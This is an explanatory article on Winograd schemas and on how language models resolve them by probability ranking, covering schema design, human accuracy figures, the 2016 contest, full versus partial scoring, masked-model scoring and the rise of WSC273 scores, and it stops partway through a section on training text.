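# Probability ranking on Winograd schemas: why language models improved, and what the improvement shows

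## What a Winograd schema tests

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, but the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example includes the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Most readers understand both sentences correctly without noticing the ambiguity.

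In the early 2010s, a few computer scientists proposed a collection of such pairs as a test of machine intelligence, and for some years programs did little better than guessing. In 2018, language models, which estimate how probable a piece of text is, began to beat the older systems with a simple method called probability ranking. To decide what "it" refers to, the program writes two versions of the sentence, one ending "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big", and picks the one to which the model gives a higher probability. The model is not trained on schemas first. What this success shows depends in part on what the designers meant the test to measure.

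### The conditions for a schema

Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 work on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Winograd pointed out that this difference matters when translating such a sentence into French, where "they" has a gender.

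Hector Levesque, of the University of Toronto, turned the example into a general recipe. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) gives the full version. Each sentence mentions two parties, the candidates, by noun phrase. The pronoun must suit either candidate, so they are two men, two women, two objects or two groups. The two sentences, or twins, are identical except for one word or short phrase, called the special word. Both twins must make sense, and the pronoun must refer to a different candidate in each. The two versions of the special word need not be opposites. In "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful", the alternative to "successful" is "available".

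Levesque and his co-authors then excluded pairs that have the form of a schema but are too easy, such as those that depend on selectional restrictions, the limits on what sort of thing a word can apply to. In one example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is paired with the same sentence ending in "carcinogenic". Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program could work out what "they" refers to while ignoring the rest of the sentence. It could learn the restriction by counting how often "pregnant" appears near "women" in a large body of text.

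Another kind of flawed schema depends on looser word association. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", either vehicle could be going fast, but "racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that the association gives away the answer. Levesque and colleagues fixed this pair by changing the racecar to a delivery truck. They also recommended arbitrary proper names, since names like "Joan" and "Susan" are not associated with one special word more than another.

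A schema can also fail by being too hard. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," "he" is Bill. If "jealous" is changed to "pleased," "he" could be either man, so the second version is useless as a test. Ideally, someone reading the sentence in ordinary text would not notice the ambiguity.

The designers assumed that these conditions would be easy to check, but most were not. In their retrospective *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) conceded that only the formal conditions, matching sentences with two noun phrases and a pronoun, are straightforward to verify. The boundary between selectional restrictions and commonsense knowledge is often unclear. The ban on association is also unclear, because someone has to decide which body of text counts and how strong a link is too strong.

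### Why the designers expected it to require knowledge

The twins are meant to defeat shortcuts. Because they differ only in the special word, any rule that ignores that word, such as "choose the noun phrase mentioned last", picks the same candidate in both. The right answers differ, so the rule is right for only one twin. On a test with one sentence drawn at random from each pair, its expected score is 50%, the same as random guessing.

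Pairing each sentence with a twin blocks some rules that work fairly well in ordinary prose. One such rule is that a pronoun opening a new clause refers to the preceding subject more often than to the object. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz) gives a schema in which a customer stabs a bank teller and "he" goes straight to the police station in one twin and to the emergency room in the other. The subject rule picks the customer both times, which is correct only for the police station.

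The arithmetic does not rule out cues that use the special word. The racecar sentences have the correct form for twins, but the association between "racecar" and "fast" is still enough to solve one of them. Only careful writing keeps such cues out. This matters for probability ranking because a language model's estimate for a sentence can depend on every word in it, including the special word.

Levesque and colleagues thought that careful authors could write "Google-proof" schemas, meaning that access to a large corpus of English would probably not help much, so long as nobody had posted the answers online. Their example was "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given", whose twin ends in "received". People write "give" and "receive" in statistically similar contexts, but the two sentences have different answers. They also wrote that it was "wildly implausible" that statistical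 properties of "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer in the councilmen schema. However, the statistics they had in mind were fairly crude. Where they worried that a schema might fail, they compared how many results Google returned for different phrases, and they warned readers not to rely heavily on those counts. Kocijan and colleagues later called that measure much too simple.

The argument is that a test-taker who can't rely on surface cues must work out what is happening in the sentence. The trophy example requires knowing that one thing won't fit inside another if the first is too big or the second too small. The councilmen example requires knowing that a council has a reason to refuse a group a permit if the council fears violence or the group advocates it. Levesque and colleagues informally used "thinking" to mean applying this kind of background knowledge, which the sentences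 don't state.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" proposes the test as a replacement for Alan Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A chatbot can get through a short conversation with jokes and evasions, and judges may disagree about the transcript. A schema has one right answer, and a non-expert can mark it. The paper states but does not defend the strong claim that anything answering a series of schemas correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense we reserve for people. It claims only that such a system would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

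They also did not insist on a method. They believed a program was most likely to succeed if it was given knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on in a formal language, along with procedures for reasoning with it. If statistical approaches over large corpora worked better, they wrote, "so be it". Later in the same paper, they added that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing that simulates reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. The two remarks are compatible only if a statistical system can acquire world knowledge from text, and much of the later argument about language models is over whether that has happened. Davis himself, in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), described the ideal outcome as one where researchers saw past the "false promise and limitations of corpus-based learning" and returned to the foundations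 of commonsense reasoning.

### Test sets and human scores

Good schemas are slow to write. Davis wrote most of the published collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three schemas an hour, and he abandoned many promising attempts. For example, he dropped "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book", and he couldn't find a way to fix the problem.

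The collection now has 150 schemas. A machine-readable version, called WSC285, contains 285 individual sentences. Many researchers report scores on only the first 273, called WSC273, to keep their results comparable with earlier work. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) later used crowdworkers to build a successor with about 44,000 problems.

Critics have pointed out that WSC273, with 273 sentences, is small. Trichelair and colleagues calculated in 2018 that the best of ten programs that guess at random would have a better than one in three chance of scoring above 55%. Kocijan and colleagues replied that the designers wanted to distinguish scores of roughly 50% from scores of roughly 95%, and that even 100 sentences are more than enough for that. A jump from 50% to 90% on WSC273 therefore cannot be luck, although a gap of two or three points between two models easily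 could be.

The designers also collected Pronoun Disambiguation Problems (PDPs), which are passages with an ambiguous pronoun, mostly from published books and some lightly edited. One, from a children's story, reads "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." PDPs are easier to collect than schemas, and they show that the problem arises in real text. But they have no twins, so a rule about word order might work on them. Some also have three or more candidates, so random guessing is right less than 50% of the time on those.

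Human accuracy is the standard for judging all other results. In 2015, David Bender gave 40 questions each to 403 online workers, who answered 92.1% correctly. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tested new material on 21 people, two thirds of them not native English speakers, and showed no one both twins of a schema. The table adds the other figures that Kocijan and colleagues collected.

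| Material | Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Published schemas (Bender's study) | 403 online workers | 92.1% |
| 89 unpublished schemas | 18 volunteers, nine for each half | 92% and 93% |
| 108 PDPs | 19 volunteers | 90.9% |
| 101 unpublished PDPs (a later test by Davis) | Volunteers, all native speakers | 96% |
| 32 schema sentences from a psycholinguistics study | Undergraduates | 93.0% |
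| Schemas recast as true-or-false inferences (WNLI) | Online workers | 96.1% |
| Schema-like sentences for measuring gender bias (WinoGender) | Online workers | 94.9% |
| WinoGrande | Online workers | 94% |
| WSC273 | Method not described | 86.5% |

The last figure comes from a footnote in a paper on gender bias and deserves little weight. The others are all between 91% and 96%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from flawed questions. The "correct" answer is the one the question's author intended, but in the 2016 trial fewer than half of the people chose that answer for three of the 178 sentences. The organisers then kept only the schemas on which nearly everyone agreed, which left 62 of the 89. So a model that scores 92% on an unfiltered set has matched people, and some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings of badly written sentences.

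### The 2016 competition

The challenge ran as a contest once, in July 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Nuance Communications, a speech-technology company, offered $25,000 for any program that scored at least 90% and came close to human performance. The first round consisted of 60 pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs). Programs that did well enough would advance to a second round of Winograd schemas.

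Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems, and that the best score on the day was 48.33%, reached by two entries. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused problems for the three systems from Quan Liu's team at the University of Science and Technology of China. With corrected files, two of them reached 58.33%, or 35 questions out of 60, which is the result people usually quote. Guessing would have earned about 45% on that set, according to Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016) in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*. The best entry therefore beat chance by about eight questions, and the other teams hardly beat it at all. Most of those other teams had built in the knowledge needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones.

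The organisers never held the second round, so the contest produced no scores on actual Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues list the winning team's system at 52.8% on WSC273, which is within the range expected from guessing and is roughly the level systems had reached before language models.

### What a language model computes

In *Probabilistic Reasoning via Deep Learning* (2016), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had already tried choosing a referent by comparing probabilities. They trained a neural network on pairs of causes and effects from a large body of text. For Joan and Susan, the method would check whether receiving help leads to thanking more often than giving help does. The network got 61% of 70 problems right, but the researchers had picked out problems about cause and effect and labelled the relevant phrases by hand. A language model doesn't need this preparation because it works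 on the original sentence.

A standard language model estimates, at each point in a text, how probable every possible next word is given the words so far. After "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown", a decent model gives "suitcase" a fair share of the probability and "because" almost none. Multiplying these estimates along the sentence yields a probability for the whole:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

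Here w₁ to wₙ are the words in order, and the bar means "given". The resulting probability is always tiny, because even an ordinary sentence is one of an enormous number that someone might have written. For a schema, we only need to know which of two such probabilities is larger.

A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. It can therefore use "too big" when filling a gap earlier in the sentence, which a left-to-right model cannot do. The product above does not apply to masked models, so researchers must define another score to rank candidates with them.

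Both kinds of model first get their abilities from pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers over a huge collection of text so that it better predicts missing or following words. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as several thousand schema-like sentences with the correct candidate marked. A fine-tuned model may do well on schemas because it has picked up regularities peculiar to such sentences. Probability ranking uses the pretrained model unchanged, so any ability to choose correctly between the trophy and the suitcase must come from general text.

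## How probability ranking chooses an antecedent

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, developed the form of probability ranking that later researchers adopted. Their language models were recurrent networks, an older design than BERT or GPT, but the method works with any model that estimates the next word from the words before it. The test supplies the pronoun and the two candidates. The program substitutes each candidate for the pronoun and compares the two resulting sentences, as in the trophy example above.

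The model assigns a probability to each of two sentences, and a separate procedure compares the probabilities to choose an antecedent. The model receives no question or instructions and doesn't produce an answer in words.

Substitution removes the pronoun, which sometimes helps identify the antecedent. In "Anna told Peter that she was late", "she" shows that Anna was late, but neither substituted sentence contains it. For this reason Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, left the substitution format out of a comparison of systems on eleven sets of pronoun problems. Winograd schemas don't have this problem, because their designers required the pronoun to suit both candidates.

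### Full and partial scoring

The comparison requires a decision about which probabilities to count, and Trinh and Le tried two answers. Write A for the words before the pronoun ("The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because"), c for the candidate ("the trophy" or "the suitcase") and B for the words after the pronoun ("is too big"). A is the prefix and B is the continuation. The two scores are:

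Full(c) = P(A, c, B)

Partial(c) = P(B | A, c)

Full scoring uses the probability of the whole substituted sentence. Partial scoring uses only the probability of the words after the candidate, given the candidate and everything before it. This needs no extra computation, because the program runs the model over the same two sentences but multiplies only the estimates for "is", "too" and "big".

The rule for multiplying probabilities along a sentence shows how the two scores are related. It splits the full score into three factors:

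P(A, c, B) = P(A) × P(c | A) × P(B | A, c)

P(A) is the probability of "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because". Both versions of the sentence begin with those words, so P(A) cancels when we compare them. P(B | A, c) is the partial score. The only other difference between the two methods is that full scoring includes P(c | A), the probability of the candidate itself at that point in the sentence.

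### Why the candidate factor misleads

The candidate factor measures how likely a writer is to put "the trophy" straight after "because". Doing so would be strange, since the sentence has just mentioned the trophy and most people would write "it". But in the test the writer did use "it", and the task is to work out what "it" refers to. A low probability of repeating a noun is little evidence about that. If anything, writers are more willing to use a pronoun when the referent is obvious.

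The candidate factor also depends on word frequency and length, which have nothing to do with reference. Common nouns get higher probabilities than rare ones, and longer candidates get lower probabilities because each additional word multiplies the score by another number below one. This puts "the brown suitcase" at a disadvantage against "the trophy".

In the trophy schema, the special word ("big" or "small") comes after the pronoun. A left-to-right model computes the candidate factor before it reaches that word, so the factor is the same in both twins and favours the same candidate. Like the rule "choose the noun phrase mentioned last", it is right for exactly one twin.

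In some schemas the special word comes before the pronoun, as in "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", where changing "yelled at" to "comforted" makes Kevin the upset one. The candidate factor can therefore differ between twins and may carry useful information. For example, a model might well give "Jim" a higher probability after "Jim yelled at Kevin because" than after "Jim comforted Kevin because". Partial scoring discards that information, although its estimate for "was so upset" still depends on the verb.

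Partial scoring assumes that, before the continuation appears, the pronoun is equally likely to refer to either candidate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this assumption visible. For each candidate, the rule multiplies the probability that the pronoun refers to it, judged before the continuation appears, by the probability of the continuation if it does. Partial scoring estimates only the second probability, using "the trophy is too big" in place of "it, meaning the trophy, is too big". Treating the first as equal is reasonable for the trophy schema, where each candidate is the answer to one of the twin sentences, but less reasonable for ordinary prose, where pronouns tend to refer to the preceding subject.

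### Partial scoring as a measure of association

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly two pieces of text go together. It compares the probability of one given the other with its probability when the other is unknown. For a candidate and a continuation, with the prefix given throughout, the definition is:

PMI(c; B | A) = log [ P(B | A, c) / P(B | A) ] = log [ P(c | A, B) / P(c | A) ]

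P(B | A) is the probability that "is too big" follows the gap, averaged over everything that might fill it, so it is the same for both candidates. Dividing both partial scores by it and taking logarithms doesn't change which is larger. Partial scoring therefore ranks the candidates in the same order as this conditional PMI.

The second form of the equation is more intuitive. P(c | A) is the probability of the candidate before the continuation is known, and P(c | A, B) is its probability afterwards. Partial scoring picks the candidate whose probability the continuation raises by the larger factor. Full scoring picks the candidate with the higher probability afterwards, because P(A, c, B) = P(A, B) × P(c | A, B) and P(A, B) is the same for both candidates.

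The same difficulty arises in other multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked the model GPT-3 which nation in North America has the most people. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. The rarer spelling had lost probability to more common ways of writing the name. To correct for this, they divided each answer's probability by its probability in a neutral context, which is a version of PMI. They also tried ranking answers by the probability of the question given the answer, as partial scoring does with a pronoun's candidates.

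The correction did not improve accuracy on every test they ran. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% on COPA, a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easy set of school science questions. An answer's own probability is sometimes useful evidence, but not in a schema whose special word follows the pronoun, because each candidate then has the same probability in both twins and is correct in only one.

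### A worked example

The following invented numbers show how the candidate factor can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose that after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because", a model gives "the trophy" a probability of 0.002 and "the suitcase" 0.010. The suitcase is five times as probable, perhaps because people write about suitcases more often. Suppose also that the model sensibly gives "is too big" a higher probability after "the trophy" than after "the suitcase", and "is too small" a higher probability after "the suitcase" than after "the trophy".

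| Continuation | Candidate | Candidate factor | Partial score | Full score, leaving out P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is too big | the trophy | 0.002 | **0.004** | 0.000008 |
| is too big | the suitcase | 0.010 | 0.0015 | **0.000015** |
| is too small | the trophy | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| is too small | the suitcase | 0.010 | **0.003** | **0.000030** |

Bold marks the winner under each score. Partial scoring gets both twins right. Full scoring selects "the suitcase" both times, so it gets one right. The continuation "is too big" favours the trophy by about 2.7 to 1, which is too little to overcome the suitcase's initial 5 to 1 advantage. With these continuation estimates, full scoring would solve both twins only if the suitcase started with between one third and 2.7 times the probability of the trophy.

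To check the PMI reading, suppose that "is too big" has a probability of 0.002 when averaged over everything that might fill the gap. Learning that the sentence ends in "is too big" then doubles the probability of "the trophy", from 0.002 to 0.004, and lowers that of "the suitcase" from 0.010 to 0.0075. Both changes are in the right direction, but "the suitcase" is still more probable. Full scoring picks the more probable candidate, so it gives the wrong answer.

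### The evidence for partial scoring

Trinh and Le found this pattern in their models' errors. Using a word-level model, they compared the two versions of each sentence word by word and looked for the position that most affected the answer. When full scoring was wrong, that position was very often the candidate itself. For example, in "The drain is clogged with hair. It has to be cleaned," full scoring chose the hair and partial scoring chose the drain. They suggested that a rare noun such as "trophy" can get such a low probability that it outweighs everything after it.

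On WSC273, full scoring made 102 errors with this model, and partial scoring corrected 64 of them. That count leaves out any answers that full scoring got right and partial scoring got wrong. Full scoring had 171 right answers, so 64 corrections with no new errors would have made 235, or 86%. The best system in the paper scored 63.7%, so partial scoring must have introduced at least about 60 new errors, and the net gain was small.

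Direct comparisons of accuracy are more informative. One word-level model scored 53.8% on WSC273 with full scoring and 56.4% with partial scoring, a difference of seven sentences. A character-level model scored 51.3% with either method. Trinh and Le also reported that partial scoring was clearly more accurate on WSC273 for all ten models they compared. The seven-sentence difference could be luck, but an advantage across ten models is harder to attribute to chance, even though all ten answered the same questions.

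They also tried a simpler repair, dividing the full score by the number of times the candidate appears in the training text. This improved full scoring for nine of the ten models on a set of 122 pronoun disambiguation problems, but it still did worse than partial scoring on WSC273. The algebra suggests that this is because dividing by the count removes the effect of the noun's general frequency but not the effect of how well the noun fits after the prefix. The corrected score therefore measures the candidate's association with the whole rest of the sentence, while partial scoring measures only its association with the continuation. When the special word comes after the pronoun, association with the prefix also favours the same candidate in both twins.

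The exception was PDP-60, the 60 problems from the 2016 competition. There the word-level model scored 60.0% with full scoring and 53.3% with partial scoring, and the character-level model scored 53.3% and 45.0%, gaps of four and five questions. Trinh and Le attributed the result to the small size of the set, and adding 62 more problems did reverse the order for almost all of their models. The lack of twins in these problems may also have contributed, since a candidate's advance probability could sometimes help, but the reversal on the larger set suggests that any such help is slight. Their best result on PDP-60 still relied on full scoring, which they chose for that test after seeing which score did better.

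The rare-noun problem persists in models newer than recurrent networks. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures how the probability of grammatical sentences changes as their words become rarer. In every pretrained model it covers, the average log-probability per word falls steadily with rarity, by 2.58 points between the most common and rarest groups. The sentences are not Winograd schemas, but the result means that newer models can still make the error in the worked example.

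### Scoring with masked models

Neither formula applies directly to a masked language model such as BERT, so researchers have adapted the idea in two main ways. Both are complicated by the models' use of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer one may be split into several. "Suitcase", for example, might become "suit" and "case".

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, hid the pronoun and measured how well each candidate filled the gap. If a candidate had two tokens, they put two masks in the sentence. They then averaged the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens:

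Fill(c) = average over the candidate's tokens of log P(token | A, masks, B)

Kocijan and colleagues designed this score mainly for fine-tuning BERT, but they also applied it to BERT without fine-tuning. The score does not solve the problem of the candidate factor, even though BERT sees the continuation when it fills the gap. For a candidate of one token, the score estimates P(c | A, B), the quantity by which full scoring ranks, so a rare noun still starts at a disadvantage. They scored GPT, a left-to-right model, by partial scoring instead, so their comparison of BERT with GPT changes both the model and the scoring method.

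Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, scored the whole substituted sentence. For a masked model, they hid each word in turn, recorded the log-probability of that word given all the others, and averaged the results over the n words of the sentence:

Score(S) = (1/n) × [ log P(w₁ | all other words) + … + log P(wₙ | all other words) ]

*Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) studies the sum of these terms, called the pseudo-log-likelihood. It is "pseudo" because the sum is not the logarithm of the sentence's probability. Zhou and colleagues justified treating the sum as that logarithm by assuming that each word is independent of the words after it. A schema violates this assumption by design, because whether "trophy" fits in the gap depends on whether "big" or "small" follows.

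The score has an unexpected advantage, however. It counts the link between the candidate and the continuation twice, once when the candidate is hidden and the continuation visible, and once the other way round. If we simplify by treating the continuation as a single unit, the terms that depend on the candidate are:

log P(c | A, B) + log P(B | A, c) = log P(c | A) + 2 × PMI(c; B | A) + a constant

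Full scoring gives the candidate factor and the PMI equal weight. Here the PMI has double weight, so the candidate factor distorts the result less. In the worked example, the 2.7 to 1 evidence for the trophy becomes about 7 to 1, which outweighs the suitcase's 5 to 1 advantage, so the method resolves both twins correctly. The actual score is more complicated because it also includes the words of the prefix. The first "trophy" is easier to predict when a second one appears later in the sentence, and the same is true of "suitcase".

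The scoring method may explain some of the gap that Zhou and colleagues found between BERT and left-to-right models. On WSC273, BERT-large scored 61.8% and GPT2-medium, a left-to-right model of similar size, scored 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues took such gaps as a sign that context on both sides helps a model learn common sense. But their formula for left-to-right models is full scoring divided by sentence length, which leaves the candidate factor at full weight.

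Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, objected to how both methods treat tokens. The gap-filling score uses one mask for a one-token candidate and two for a two-token candidate, so the number of masks is a hint about the length of the missing word. The score also measures how likely "trophy" is among single tokens, but how likely "suit" and "case" are among pairs, so the two probabilities aren't comparable even after averaging over tokens makes them similar in size.

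The whole-sentence score has the opposite fault, since it is computed by hiding only one piece of a word at a time. When the model predicts "case", it can see "suit", so the answer is nearly certain. A word that is very unlikely in the sentence can still get a high score, because the model can predict each piece from the others.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, confirmed that this inflates the scores of words with several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess from the other two. In their main test set, the effect was strong enough that longer sentences tended to score as more probable than shorter ones. They fix this by hiding the target piece together with all later pieces of the same word. The model then predicts "so" with the rest of the word hidden, "uven" with "so" visible and "ir" hidden,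 and "ir" with both earlier pieces visible.

The change raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.3 points on BLiMP, a large set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. That is a small improvement, though BLiMP's pairs are tightly matched. On schemas, the change stops rare, many-token nouns from getting an undeserved bonus, but it also restores the ordinary penalty for rarity, which partial scoring was meant to remove. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge that their method still fixes the number of tokens in advance, so the first objection still applies.

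Elazar and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the special word instead. They replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate, as in "because the trophy is too [mask]", and compared the probabilities of "large" and "small". Both options then fill the same single mask. But they had to drop sentences whose special word is longer than one token, which left 226 from WSC273.

This version has a different source of bias. Both options follow the same noun, so the candidate's probability no longer matters, but the special word's own probability does. If "large" is a more common way to end the sentence than "small", it has an advantage whichever noun comes before it. Elazar and colleagues also accepted that their version might test a different ability from the original. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same problems in both formats, it reached 66.1% in the original format and 70.1% in the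 new one, so a model's scores on the two formats are not interchangeable.

### What a comparison of probabilities measures

These methods all assume that a model's probabilities reveal whether a sentence makes sense. Probability depends on many other things, and linguists have faced the same difficulty in using it to study grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, proposed a theory of when such comparisons are informative. They treat a sentence as the result of two things: a message m that somebody wants to express, and a variable g that is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error. The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

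P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence almost always comes from the one message it correctly expresses. The sum then reduces to log P(s) ≈ log P(m), so the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the probability that someone wants to express that message.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with "He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store". Both are grammatical, but the first should be more probable because people refer to some male person far more often than to someone called Cordelia. This difference in message probability can even outweigh a grammatical error, so a model that has learned the rule for "herself" may still give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself". A fair test of grammar must therefore compare sentences with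 nearly the same message, so that P(m) cancels.

They tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, no score separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. The probability that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The theory predicts this, because messages vary so much in probability that the variation obscures the effect of grammar.

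"The trophy is too big" and "the suitcase is too big" are both grammatical, so under this theory their probabilities differ because their messages differ. Probability ranking relies on this difference, which a grammar test tries to remove. In this theory, a message includes the choice of wording as well as the situation described, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are two messages about the same event. Repeating "the trophy" instead of writing "it" is also a choice of wording. Full scoring therefore compares the candidate factor as well as the plausibility of the two situations.

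*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that matched comparisons are unreliable. It compares 50 grammatical sentences with versions that are ungrammatical, odd in meaning or odd in context, and with acceptable versions that end in a rarer pair of words. The last comparison is the important control, because if a model's probability drops as much for rare wording as for nonsense, the drop doesn't reliably indicate either. The versions with odd meanings are the closest parallel to schemas, where a wrong substitution usually produces a grammatical sentence that makes poor sense.

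Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found a failure of this kind in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, which tested whether 35 pretrained models gave possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. In the hardest pairs, the possible event was unusual and the impossible one contained a related word. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". Every model performed at or below chance on these pairs, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The association between cars and brakes affected the probabilities more than the fact that a brake cannot issue a ticket.

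This result applies more directly to full scoring than to partial scoring. In the English sentences, the word that differs comes last, so the shared prefix cancels and there is no continuation to score. The comparison therefore depends only on the probability of a noun in its context, which is the candidate factor. Partial scoring leaves that factor out, but association can still affect the probability of the continuation. "Was going so fast" may be more probable after "the racecar" than after "the school bus" whatever the rest of the sentence describes. A high PMI can come from a link between two words or from an understanding of why one object fails to fit inside another, and we cannot determine which from the score alone.

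## What raised the scores

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers raised the record on WSC273 from 52.8% to about 90%. They changed the models' training text, the size of the models and the form of the question. Some also fine-tuned their models on similar problems, so those results don't come from probability ranking alone.

### The record on WSC273

The system that scored 52.8% combined word representations, three knowledge bases and a classifier trained on labelled problems. Trinh and Le beat it in 2018 using language models alone. One word-level model scored 56.4%. An ensemble of ten models, which pooled their scores for each candidate, reached 61.5%. Adding four models trained on a corpus called STORIES brought the ensemble to 63.7%.

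Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). Its largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They substituted the candidates as Trinh and Le had done, plotted the results of full and partial scoring for four model sizes, and reported a score of 70.7% for GPT-2. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported 88.3% for a model with 175 billion parameters, using partial scoring and no solved examples in the input. The paper marks this score with an asterisk because some of the schemas were in GPT-3's training text.

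Two fine-tuned systems appeared between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kocijan's team reached 72.5% with BERT in May 2019, and Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande that November.

| System | WSC273 | Sentences right | Pure ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge bases and a trained classifier | 52.8% | 144 | No |
| One word-level recurrent model | 56.4% | 154 | Yes |
| Ten recurrent models | 61.5% | 168 | Yes |
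| One word-level model trained on STORIES | 62.6% | 171 | Yes, but with text chosen to resemble the questions |
| Fourteen recurrent models, four trained on STORIES | 63.7% | 174 | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Smallest model in the GPT-3 series (125 million parameters) | 66.3% | 181 | Yes |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 70.7% | 193 | Yes |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 198 | No |
| GPT-3 series (1.3 billion) | 76.9% | 210 | Yes |
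| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 88.3% | 241 | Yes |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 246 | No |

GPT-2, with no training on schemas, came within five sentences of the score that a fine-tuned BERT reached later the same year, in May 2019. Kocijan and colleagues left this and the other ranking results out of their timeline of the challenge, which goes from BERT-based systems at guessing level in 2018 to the fine-tuned BERT. The omission makes fine-tuning look like the source of all the progress.

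### Which gains could be luck

WSC273 is a sample of the schemas that someone might have written, so a model's score on it would vary somewhat from one such sample to another. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of sentences. With 273 sentences, it is 3.0 points at 50% accuracy, 2.8 at 70% and 1.8 at 90%. A program that guesses will score between about 44% and 56% nineteen times in twenty.

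The first ranking result, 56.4%, is just outside that range. A guessing program would get 154 or more sentences right about one time in fifty. That would be fairly good evidence that ranking works at all if Trinh and Le had tried only one model with one scoring method, but they had tried several combinations, so this score alone leaves some doubt. The ten-model score of 61.5% removes that doubt, since it is almost four standard errors above chance.

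Gaps between systems are harder to establish because both scores are uncertain. If two systems scoring around 60% make unrelated errors, the gap between them has a standard error of about 4 points, or 12 sentences. The single model's ten-sentence lead over the older system is therefore weak evidence of progress, as is the six-sentence gain from adding four models to the ensemble. Even GPT-2's 19-sentence lead over the fourteen-model ensemble is less than two standard errors. GPT-2's 49-sentence lead over the 52.8% system and GPT-3's 48-sentence lead over GPT-2 are clearly real.

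These calculations are rough. Systems often fail on the same sentences, so a gap between their scores is more reliable than the formula suggests. Twin sentences also break the assumption that each sentence is an independent trial, since a model that picks the same candidate in both will score about 50% with hardly any luck involved.

### The training text

Trinh and Le directly tested how training text affects scores. They trained word-level and character-level models on five corpora: LM-1-Billion (a standard set of a billion words), web pages from Common Crawl, passages from the question-answering test SQuAD, books from Project Gutenberg, and STORIES. They built STORIES from the roughly one million Common Crawl documents that shared the most phrases with the test questions. Most of these documents were stories, with long chains of events and many pronouns.

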